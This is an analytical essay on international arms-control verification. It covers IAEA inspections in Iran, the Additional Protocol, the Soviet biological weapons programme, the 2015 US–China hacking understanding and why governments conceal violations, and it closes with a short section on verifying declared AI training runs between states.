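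The deal worked well at first. Then President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. Iran waited about a year before it began to exceed the enrichment limits, and it kept the inspections in place for longer. In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's former weapons programme, was shot dead. Within days parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol unless sanctions eased. Sanctions did not ease, and Iran ended the extra inspections in February 2021.

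Sabotage later affected monitoring directly. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, along with the IAEA's cameras there. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs had used the cameras, an idea that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called absurd. Iran refused to let the agency install new cameras for about six months, then agreed in December after the agency let Iranian experts examine one. The Open Skies Treaty had similarly let countries inspect the aircraft used to observe them.

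### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants and killed more than ten nuclear scientists.

Until then, the IAEA had been monitoring more than 20,000 centrifuges at those plants. It was carrying out hundreds of inspections a year in Iran (Rauf, 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). After the strikes, Iran's parliament passed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and left the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, to decide on each request. Inspectors who had sheltered in a UN compound in Tehran left the country.

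The break was only partial at first. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and Iran promised to report on the bombed sites, though without a deadline. Nineteen days later Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended, and Iran again cut cooperation. Even so, in November the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many undamaged sites. The board then passed another critical resolution, and Iran declared the Cairo arrangement over.

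On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This war was less clearly aimed at nuclear sites than the one in 2025. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) says it hit nuclear facilities, while The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports no major strikes on them since 2025. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi said the memorandum required access for inspectors. Tehran replied that its key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

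There is still no final deal. In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not visit bombed sites without an agreed protocol for inspections in wartime (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)). By late November, he was ruling out inspections under threat while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026)). The only inspections in the autumn quarter took place at the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and has little to do with making a bomb.

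Inspectors most want to find 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. The IAEA is supposed to check such material every month but has not seen it since June 2025. It also wants to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before the strikes. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

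The information inspectors collect would also be useful to an attacker. Iran argued in November 2026 that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that there was no guarantee it would not use the findings for further attacks. It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep Iran's information confidential. The United States and the three European governments called this stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections.

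There is no public evidence that IAEA inspectors helped to choose the targets in 2025. Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for years, and other governments had found both before Iran declared them. Iran's fear of inspections is more reasonable for the missing uranium than for the wrecked buildings, because the uranium would fit into about 16 small cylinders and Iran may have moved it. But a state that wanted to keep the option of a bomb would also hide the stockpile and give the same reasons in public. As with Iraq in the 1990s, outsiders can't tell the two motives apart by looking at which sites are closed to inspectors.

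### What changed Iran's behaviour

| Date | Event | What Iran did about inspections |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | IAEA board refers Iran to the Security Council | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| 2010–12 | Stuxnet discovered; four scientists killed | Accused the IAEA, but continued routine inspections |
| July 2015 | Offer of sanctions relief | Accepted the most intrusive inspections so far |
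| May 2018 | US leaves the deal | Kept the inspections for almost three years |
| November 2020 | Killing of Fakhrizadeh, with sanctions still in force | Ended the extra inspections in February 2021 |
| June 2021 | Sabotage at Karaj | Kept out replacement cameras until December |
| June 2025 | Israeli and US strikes | Suspended cooperation |
| September 2025 | Return of UN sanctions | Cut back the cooperation that had resumed |
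| 2026 | War and threats of new strikes | Allowed inspections only at Bushehr in the autumn quarter |

Secret sabotage alone explains little of the inspectors' loss of access in Iran. Iran accepted its strictest inspections after Stuxnet, and the clearest loss of access that followed sabotage affected one workshop for half a year. But sabotage did affect the nuclear work. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent.

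The killings probably had a larger effect, but mainly on timing. The killings of 2010 to 2012 did not stop the 2015 deal. Fakhrizadeh's death helped the 2020 law pass parliament quickly, but lawmakers had already been working on the bill, and it made the end of inspections depend on whether sanctions were lifted. This suggests the American exit was the main cause of the decline between 2019 and 2021. Iran had kept most of its side of the deal, which included the extra inspections, while it expected the benefits. It began breaching the deal a year after those benefits disappeared.

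The strikes of 2025 explain the much deeper break that followed. Routine inspections had survived 15 years of sabotage and assassinations and the American withdrawal, but they stopped within weeks of open attack. The effect of the strikes is hard to isolate, because the board censured Iran a day before them and sanctions returned three months after. Inspections partly recovered that autumn, which suggests that an attack need not end them for good, and that sanctions and further threats helped to do so. An anonymous Tehran-based analyst, writing for the Stimson Center in 2025, gives weight to all of these causes but describes the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes as the final straw. The article is good evidence of how Iran's leaders saw the break, though it provides no internal government documents.

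The difference between Stuxnet and the strikes is also consistent with Coe and Vaynman's model. Stuxnet did limited damage, and its makers could deny responsibility. The strikes showed that the United States and Israel were willing to bomb Iran, which made knowing the location of anything still intact far more valuable to them. Rauf notes that the Western governments could not credibly promise to leave Iran's facilities alone until inspectors had accounted for its uranium, while Iran wants that promise before it shows anyone the uranium.

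### Cyber programmes after Stuxnet

Stuxnet had a clearer effect on Iran's hacking than on its dealings with inspectors. Iran already had hackers, and a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army had defaced Twitter in December 2009. After the attack on Natanz, the government put more money and organisation into hacking, and in March 2012 Khamenei set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to direct internet policy. That August a virus wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. The US Justice Department later charged seven Iranians with flooding the websites of 46 banks and other financial companies with traffic between 2011 and 2013.

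An April 2013 NSA memo leaked by Snowden said that Iran had learned from cyberattacks against it, citing one that erased data in its oil industry a few months before the attack on Aramco. The NSA had an interest in presenting Iran as a threat, but the memo was an internal briefing and acknowledged that Western attacks had taught Iran something.

Other countries already had a reason to develop military cyber capabilities before Stuxnet came to light in 2010, because the United States had ordered the creation of its Cyber Command in June 2009. Stuxnet showed that software could break machinery in a guarded plant with no internet connection, and that the attacker would face no formal penalty. In 2015 a UN group of experts, which included Americans, Russians and Chinese, recommended that states not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The General Assembly endorsed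 the recommendation that December. In the same month, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military officers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine.

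## Hidden weapons programmes that were found out

The Additional Protocol, which Iran signed in 2003 and later stopped applying, exists largely because inspectors found Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991. At about the same time, it emerged that the Soviet Union had employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme that breached the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Governments have still not agreed on a way to verify compliance with the treaty.

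### What safeguards missed in Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In practice, under the model agreement that the agency's board approved in 1971, inspectors checked little beyond what each state declared. This worked for the declared material. In the fullest history of the later reform of these safeguards, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) found no significant diversion of declared material under these agreements.

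Iraq did not declare most of its nuclear weapons work. Some of this work, such as secretly separating plutonium and enriching uranium, plainly broke its safeguards agreement. But the agreement also had gaps that made the violations hard to notice, and the 1997 Additional Protocol addressed those gaps almost one by one.

| Subject | Old agreement | What Iraq did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | Routine access to agreed points in declared facilities | Used undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha for enrichment and plutonium work | Access to any place on the site, normally at 24 hours' notice |
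| Uranium ore | No routine reports until the material was pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Made over 100 tons of concentrate at Al Qaim | Reports on mines and concentration plants |
| Work without nuclear material | No reports | Made and tested centrifuge and magnet parts | Reports on fuel-cycle research and on factories making listed equipment |
| Trade in equipment | No reports | Bought centrifuge parts and power supplies abroad | Reports on exports of listed equipment |
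| New plants | Plans due 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Had several large plants under construction | Earlier notice, from 1992, and ten-year plans for the fuel cycle |

The IAEA could request a "special inspection" elsewhere in a country. Governments regarded such a request as an accusation, so the agency needed strong evidence, which it had no good way to get. In the year before the Gulf War, several member governments were tracking and intercepting parts for Iraq's secret centrifuges, and at least one already suspected the enrichment plant at Tarmiya. None gave the agency a location to visit. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have been enough for a special inspection anyway.

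### From 1991 to the Additional Protocol

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, asked governments in 1991 to give the inspection system "sharper teeth". The agency's board began with steps that needed no new agreement. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the right to special inspections but said they should be rare. It also asked states to submit the designs of new plants much earlier, and in 1993 it set up voluntary reporting of nuclear exports.

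North Korea soon tested the right to special inspections. It had declared in 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single run. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant with cloth, and the traces pointed to several runs. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two disguised buildings that seemed to hold waste from the process. In 1993 the board demanded access to them, and North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. With better techniques and foreign intelligence, the agency had been able to expose a false declaration under the old agreement, but it could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

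South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked. They investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert that the government had hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Its cooperation gave the IAEA practical experience in judging whether a state had declared everything.

The agency spent the next three years on legal studies and field trials, and in June 1996 it gave the board a draft protocol. A committee open to all member states negotiated the text between July 1996 and April 1997. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that, besides the wider reporting and access, the protocol provides for environmental sampling at any location. Inspectors may also ask to visit other places in the country to settle a question or an inconsistency.

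Countries with large nuclear industries worried about costs and trade secrets. Brazil complained that one of its plants bought equipment from at least a hundred companies, all of which might become subject to inspection. Germany stalled until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl, according to research by Oliver Meier that Rosenthal and colleagues cite. The final text therefore requires less than the United States and the agency had wanted. It leaves out equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and it requires routine reports of exports but not of imports. Under a rule called managed access, a state may also restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion.

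Many states also objected to rules that would bind only countries without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers responded by accepting some or all of the measures themselves. The United States accepted all of them, with exceptions for national security, while Russia and China accepted only those that could reveal something about other countries' programmes.

Rosenthal and colleagues credit the outcome to American leadership, steady work by the IAEA's staff and these compromises, and add that Iraq, having lost a war, could not influence the debate. The US Department of Energy paid for their study, and they may overrate Washington's part. But the drafts and meeting records confirm the compromises, and although the reform took six years, the board could hardly have moved as easily as it did if Iraq had been a powerful member with allies to protect it.

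### Who applies the protocol now

States may choose whether to conclude an Additional Protocol, but it binds them once it is in force. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 47 states had only a comprehensive safeguards agreement at the end of 2024.

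Most of the states without an Additional Protocol have little or no nuclear industry. In March 2009, Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico were the only treaty members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force. Mexico has since brought one into force. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Brazil objects to making the protocol, a voluntary measure, the standard for everyone, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

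Even where a protocol is in force, the IAEA must work through its questions about a country before it can conclude that all nuclear material there has remained in peaceful use. For 2024 it reached that conclusion for 75 states, not much more than half of those with both agreements. Hibbs notes that Russia and some others have resisted the agency's plans to tailor inspections to each state's whole nuclear profile, because they fear being held to obligations they never agreed to. The protocol, meant to close the gaps exposed in Iraq, covers most of the world, but not the country whose programme now causes the most concern.

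### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but set up no inspections. In 1973, a year after signing it, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons. The first strong hint of a Soviet weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

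By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence had gathered a good deal of evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it took a defector to get their leaders' attention. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989 and described the programme's scale. President Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who invited their experts to visit.

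The two sides spent months arguing over access, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors saw four sites that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk, staff kept them out of the plague laboratories by citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, a technician admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then denied it. In Leningrad, the hosts said that milling machines in sealed chambers were for grinding salt. A Soviet team toured four American sites that December and claimed that the derelict remains of the pre-1969 American programme were a reserve capability.

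Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part in both sets of visits on the Soviet side, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed the deception. That year Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued after the convention took effect, banned further work, and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The visits and the defectors' evidence probably encouraged these steps, but he also had less reason than Gorbachev to defend what Soviet generals had done.

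In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the number of people in its military biological programmes and cut the programmes' research funding by 30 percent. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The three governments also planned to examine military facilities, exchange accounts of past programmes and help convert old plants to civilian use.

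### Why the visits stopped

Between October 1993 and January 1994, American and British teams visited three new Russian sites and returned to Obolensk. At the new sites they saw large production halls in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for weapons-filling lines. This evidence was inconclusive, since the teams saw no weapons and similar equipment can have civilian uses. Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site, so a team could not enter a neighbouring building without using up another of its four visits.

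Russia also insisted on visiting the other side's facilities. In February 1994 its experts went to two Pfizer sites in the United States. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visits probably did Pfizer no commercial harm, but its anger spread through the American drug industry, which became a lasting opponent of inspections. A British company, Evans Medical, hosted a similar visit in Liverpool that March with government advisers present, and had little trouble showing that it made no weapons.

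The main obstacle was access to Russia's military laboratories, because the visits to Biopreparat had covered only the programme's civilian side. When the three governments met in 1994, the Americans and British described their own former programmes in confidence, but Russia's account fell far short of what they expected. Russia never let them into its military sites. The Americans and British had other business with Russia that seemed more urgent and more likely to succeed. The exchange ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister, which the Americans did not answer.

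The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites he knew, and Russia dismantled some equipment at Obolensk. But the visits never established whether the military programme had ended.

### The failed protocol of 2001

Even before Yeltsin's admission, some governments wanted to add inspections to the convention. In September 1991 its members agreed to have experts study the question, partly because of fears about Iraq's biological weapons. Formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text under which states would declare their most relevant facilities, receive visits, and face investigations if others suspected a violation.

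The United States rejected the text in July 2001, arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. Diplomats had expected American criticism, but few had foreseen that Washington would refuse to go on negotiating, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. Other countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan, had earlier resisted moving to the chairman's text. American negotiators had also already secured changes that weakened it, so they were partly responsible for the flaws they complained of.

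In September *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. Government researchers had built and tested a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet, assembled a mock germ factory from ordinary parts, and planned to reproduce a modified Russian strain of anthrax. The Pentagon said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. Some experts thought the work broke the convention, and the government had reportedly left it out of its annual declarations to the UN. The revelation came too late to have caused the American rejection, but it suggested a motive.

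The United States had long wanted to protect its biodefence work from inspection. This was reasonable, because a list of what a country tests its defences against also shows what they might miss. But the Soviet Union had hidden its weapons programme behind similar claims of defensive and medical research, so a rule exempting such work would have exempted most of what the visitors wanted to see in Russia.

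Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States that autumn, but Washington's position did not change. At a conference in Geneva in November, the American delegate, John Bolton, accused Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya of running secret biological weapons programmes. The meeting broke up in December without agreement. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia has since called for the negotiations to resume. *Biological Weapons Convention*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports that the United States listed three Russian defence ministry sites in 2020 as part of a biological weapons programme.

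Prospects for strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention have not improved much. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. That December its members met for only one day because Russia had blocked the agenda (The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*). Dando and Whitby (2025) think two decades have been wasted and expect that any real strengthening will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

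### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

The United States and China reached a deal after a different kind of exposure, in which no treaty had been broken. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, published a report tracing the theft of data from 141 organisations to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel. China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. Neither the report nor the charges produced an agreement. In August 2015, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping was due to visit, *The Washington Post* reported that the United States was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets.

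On 25 September 2015 the US and Chinese presidents announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so China could still target agencies such as the US government's personnel office, from which hackers had taken the records of some 22 million people. The two countries agreed to hold regular ministerial talks and to answer each other's requests for help, but the agreement included no inspections or penalties.

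The best-known evidence that hacking fell comes from FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. In June 2016 it reported on 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and found that the number of break-ins had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, his campaign against corruption, and American exposure of the hackers. CrowdStrike, a competitor, had reported attempts on seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, with the first coming a day after it.

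Both companies could see only their own customers' networks, and some of the apparent decline may have reflected better concealment. Chinese hacking was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it linked to the ministry with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computers, in a campaign it said dated back to 2014. As far as outsiders could measure, the reduction lasted perhaps two or three years, and the agreement was only part of the reason for it.

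### Comparing the conditions

| Condition | Iraq, nuclear | Soviet Union, biological | China, commercial hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the exposed state | Defeated and under sanctions | Weakened, but a nuclear power | Major power facing sanctions |
| Specific fix | Wider access and reporting | Declarations and visits of disputed value | A promise to stop |
| Ease of inspection | Fairly good | Poor | Poor, though victims may notice break-ins |
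| Institution to apply the fix | IAEA | None | None; ministerial talks |
| Result | Protocol now in force in 140 states | No verification | Fewer detected break-ins for two or three years |

Iraq's defeat gave inspectors access that no ordinary treaty provides, so they learned exactly how the programme had escaped notice. It also left Iraq unable to obstruct the new rules for everyone else. Russia, however, could keep visitors out of its military laboratories. Russia and the United States both had secrets to protect, and a protocol without either of them would have been of little use.

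Defeat alone does not explain the difference, because North Korea had not lost a war. It refused the special inspection and stayed outside the new system, but the IAEA's members did not need its consent and still agreed on the protocol. A general reform can succeed even if the state that prompted it keeps cheating.

Nuclear inspection rules were easier to fix than biological ones because of the technology involved. A bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take special equipment to make and leave traces that inspectors can pick up by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Biological weapons are harder to detect because a vaccine factory and a germ weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and staff can destroy a culture before inspectors reach the building. Thousands of institutions also do research relevant to biological weapons, according to Responsible Statecraft.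 Inspection can still succeed when inspectors have years of access and the government cannot send them home. UNSCOM found Iraq's biological programme by tracing imports of growth medium.

Commercial secrecy is the weakest of the explanations for the failure in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, sends inspectors into private chemical plants, and the American chemical industry helped design the system over years of negotiations. The drug companies' first experience of inspections was a hurried visit by Russian experts, and their government did little to persuade them afterwards. This suggests that industry's resistance depends partly on how governments deal with companies, although drug companies also have more to lose than chemical companies if a competitor obtains a single microbial strain.

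The IAEA's existence also saved a lot of time. It already had inspectors, laboratories, a budget and a board that met several times a year, so governments only had to extend its powers. Negotiators on biological weapons had to design a new organisation and settle every dispute about access before they had seen any inspections under the new rules.

These cases can't show which condition matters most. Nearly all the favourable conditions were present in Iraq and nearly all were missing in the Soviet case, so several explanations fit each outcome. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and three cases cover at most three. The hacking case does show that a power that has been found out may make a deal without inspections or an institution behind it, at least under threat of sanctions.

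Another problem is that these three cases were chosen because their outcomes are well known and contrast neatly, which tends to make any pattern look stronger than it is. The selection also cannot include programmes that no one has found. All three cases took place in unusual circumstances. The first two came as the Cold War ended, when Washington had exceptional influence, and the third came just before a state visit that both presidents wanted to go well.

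## Why governments often keep what they find secret

Some hidden programmes are missing from the historical record because nobody found them, and others because a government found them and kept quiet. In the 1980s the United States knew something about Iraq's secret nuclear work but did not share it, and other countries realised this only after the Gulf War. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), count Iraq among five nuclear programmes that Washington helped to conceal, although it was the strongest supporter of the rule against such programmes.

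### Protecting the source

A government that publicizes evidence of a violation may lose its means of getting such evidence. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), call this the *disclosure dilemma*. It arises when a government would gain from proving that another state broke a rule but would also be harmed by how others adapt to the disclosure. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders used the warning to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

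The United States suffered a similar loss in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By releasing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, it won support for President Kennedy and exposed a broken Soviet pledge. But the following March, the director of the CIA wrote that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

Governments can publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it, but this seldom persuades anyone who doubts them. The accuser usually has a stake in the outcome, so others suspect manipulation. Sharing the raw intelligence only with close allies doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Carnegie and Carson, Washington might trust Britain and Australia with it but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

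### Telling an international body in confidence

A government can also give its evidence to an international organisation that keeps the details secret, checks them and publishes only its findings. Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked this way. The United States had helped create and fund it but at first withheld intelligence about who had ordered the atrocities. After the tribunal introduced procedures to protect secret evidence, the United States shared more, which helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

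Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, test whether governments share more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when it can protect what they share. They collected new data on the intelligence governments gave the agency and examined every known case of a state seeking nuclear weapons. As the agency's protection improved, governments shared more, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

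The first result is fairly easy to believe, because governments told the agency much more about North Korea than they had about Iraq. The second is harder to attribute to secrecy. The book compares conditions before and after organisations improved their protection, and the IAEA's improvements came as the Cold War ended and the agency was getting wider powers of inspection. Either change could also have discouraged states from building secret facilities. The number of suspected facilities may also fall because states have learned to hide them better.

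Confidential sharing has limits even when the organisation does its job. The government with the intelligence still decides what to share, and it has little reason to incriminate its friends. Hibbs (2012) points out in *Intel Inside* that it may also degrade photographs before sharing them, which makes them harder to authenticate. Russia complained that the IAEA's inspections had become "intelligence-driven", and feared that bad information would give the United States and its allies an excuse to interfere in countries where Russia had interests.

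In November 2012 the Associated Press published a document, said to be Iranian, with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. Officials from a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked it. Hibbs concluded from conversations with likely insiders that the IAEA had probably already seen it and debated whether it was genuine. The leak gave Iran's ambassador an opening to argue that the West was using the agency to spy on weaker states. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, judges that effective verification depends on states sharing intelligence with the IAEA, despite the risks to both sides.

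### When exposure weakens the rule

A government might keep a violation secret even if it could publish what it knows without endangering a source. Carnegie and Carson identify two ways in which news of a violation can lead other states to break the same rule. States that learn cheating is common may expect less disgrace if they cheat too, and a state may want the same weapons for protection if it learns that a neighbour or enemy is arming.

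Their formal model has three states. An offender may break the rule, an enforcer always finds out, and a bystander finds out only if the enforcer tells it. Let *b* be what the bystander would gain by arming, *d* the extra security that arming would give it if the offender is armed, and Ω what it would lose by being one more state that breaks the rule. Exposure is dangerous when

b < Ω < b + d

The bystander then keeps the rule if it knows the offender is unarmed, but arms if it knows the offender is armed. The enforcer does best to hide a violation that it cannot reverse, as long as the bystander will keep the rule when it hears nothing. This requires

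p(Ω − b) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(Ω − b − d) > 0

*p* is the chance that the offender has little to gain from cheating and so never does, and *q* is the chance that the enforcer has enough leverage to make a cheater stop. If b is 2, d is 3, Ω is 4, and p and q are both 0.5, the sum is 0.75 and silence keeps the bystander from arming. If p is 0.1 and q is still 0.5, the sum is −0.25 and the bystander arms on suspicion alone, even if the offender has not cheated.

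Secrecy can damage an agreement as well as protect it. Once states know that the enforcer hides some violations, they have less reason to believe that others are complying when it reports none. A monitor that had to report every violation would avoid this problem, but it would also publicise violations that nobody could reverse.

Carnegie and Carson compared this reasoning with American decisions about 13 secret nuclear programmes, relying heavily on declassified documents.

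| | Washington expected the offender to back down | Washington did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Others unlikely to follow** | Revealed: Algeria, Libya | Revealed: Brazil, Argentina |
| **Others likely to follow** | Revealed: South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

The documents on Israel are the most explicit about the reasons for secrecy. In 1969 American officials believed that Israel already had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that if this became known, Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection or eventually build bombs, and other countries would be less willing to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that July that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon met the Israeli prime minister,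 Golda Meir, in September, and the two governments then kept the programme officially secret, even after *The New York Times* reported on it in 1970.

South Korea, by contrast, depended on American trade, loans and military protection. When Washington discovered South Korea's weapons programme in 1975, it warned potential suppliers and let its officials talk to the press, and the country suspended the programme in December 1976.

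All 13 cases fit the theory, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Carnegie and Carson judged both the conditions and the outcome themselves, and they counted private warnings to other governments as "publicity". They concede that the United States had other reasons to shield Pakistan. They reject the simpler explanation that Washington protected its friends, partly because Iraq was not an ally, but Iraq is a weak counterexample because the United States backed it against Iran for much of the 1980s. The Israeli papers are stronger evidence because officials set out the reasoning in private at the time.

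The study also had to leave out Yugoslavia's nuclear programme because important American documents are still classified. Research on concealment can cover only secrets that governments have since released.

If Carnegie and Carson are right, governments have tended to reveal violations that they could reverse or that nobody was likely to copy, and to hide the ones most likely to start an arms race. The known cases would then make exposure look safer than it is. Leaks meant to wreck a negotiation could bias the public record the other way, and nobody knows how many hidden violations or leaks of this kind there are.

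### Revealing one's own capabilities

A government must also choose whether to reveal its own secret weapons and methods of spying. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, examine capabilities that may stop working once an enemy knows about them, such as a way to disable missiles through a flaw in their software. A weapon cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. But the enemy may not believe a claim without proof, and a demonstration may show it how to counter the weapon.

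One argument is that a government should conceal a capability if it could not replace it and the enemy could counter it cheaply. It can reveal a capability that it could replace, if the enemy would be slow to respond. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union, the Soviets took countermeasures, and American forces needed years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

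In 1983, however, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. Green and Long think that officials may have accepted the loss of this source because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist expensive changes to their procedures. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the outcome.

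A later article, Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), applies the same two conditions to long peacetime rivalries, in which governments have more reason to show their strength than earlier scholars had assumed. Holmes (2020) replies in *Article Review 145* that a government need not choose between showing everything and showing nothing. A navy can let rivals know that it can hit ships at a certain distance without explaining how. Green and Long had described a similar case from the 1980s, when the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false details about how.

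In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state had to catch about 31 percent of attempts to cheat to deter its rival. If a government can catch 40 percent but hides its methods so well that its rival believes the figure is 20 percent, the rival will cheat and the deal will fail, even though the monitoring was good enough. Before any cheating takes place, a government may therefore have to reveal some of its ability to detect it.

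### Undeclared training runs and flaws in a rival's systems

Suppose several states agree to declare every AI training run above a certain size, and one of them learns of an undeclared run in a rival state through an informant or an intercepted message. If it announces this, the rival will look for the informant or change how it communicates. Complaining in private would keep the news from other states but still alert the rival, which is the state most able to shut off the source.

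The timing of disclosure would matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. A state can stop a training run that is under way, but a finished model is a set of files that are easy to copy, and it is very hard to prove that every copy has been deleted. Carnegie and Carson's argument implies that a government should disclose what it knows while the run can still be stopped. After that it has more reason to stay silent, especially if the news would push other states to start their own runs. But evidence is likely to be weakest at the start, when a large training run may look like any other heavy use of a data centre.

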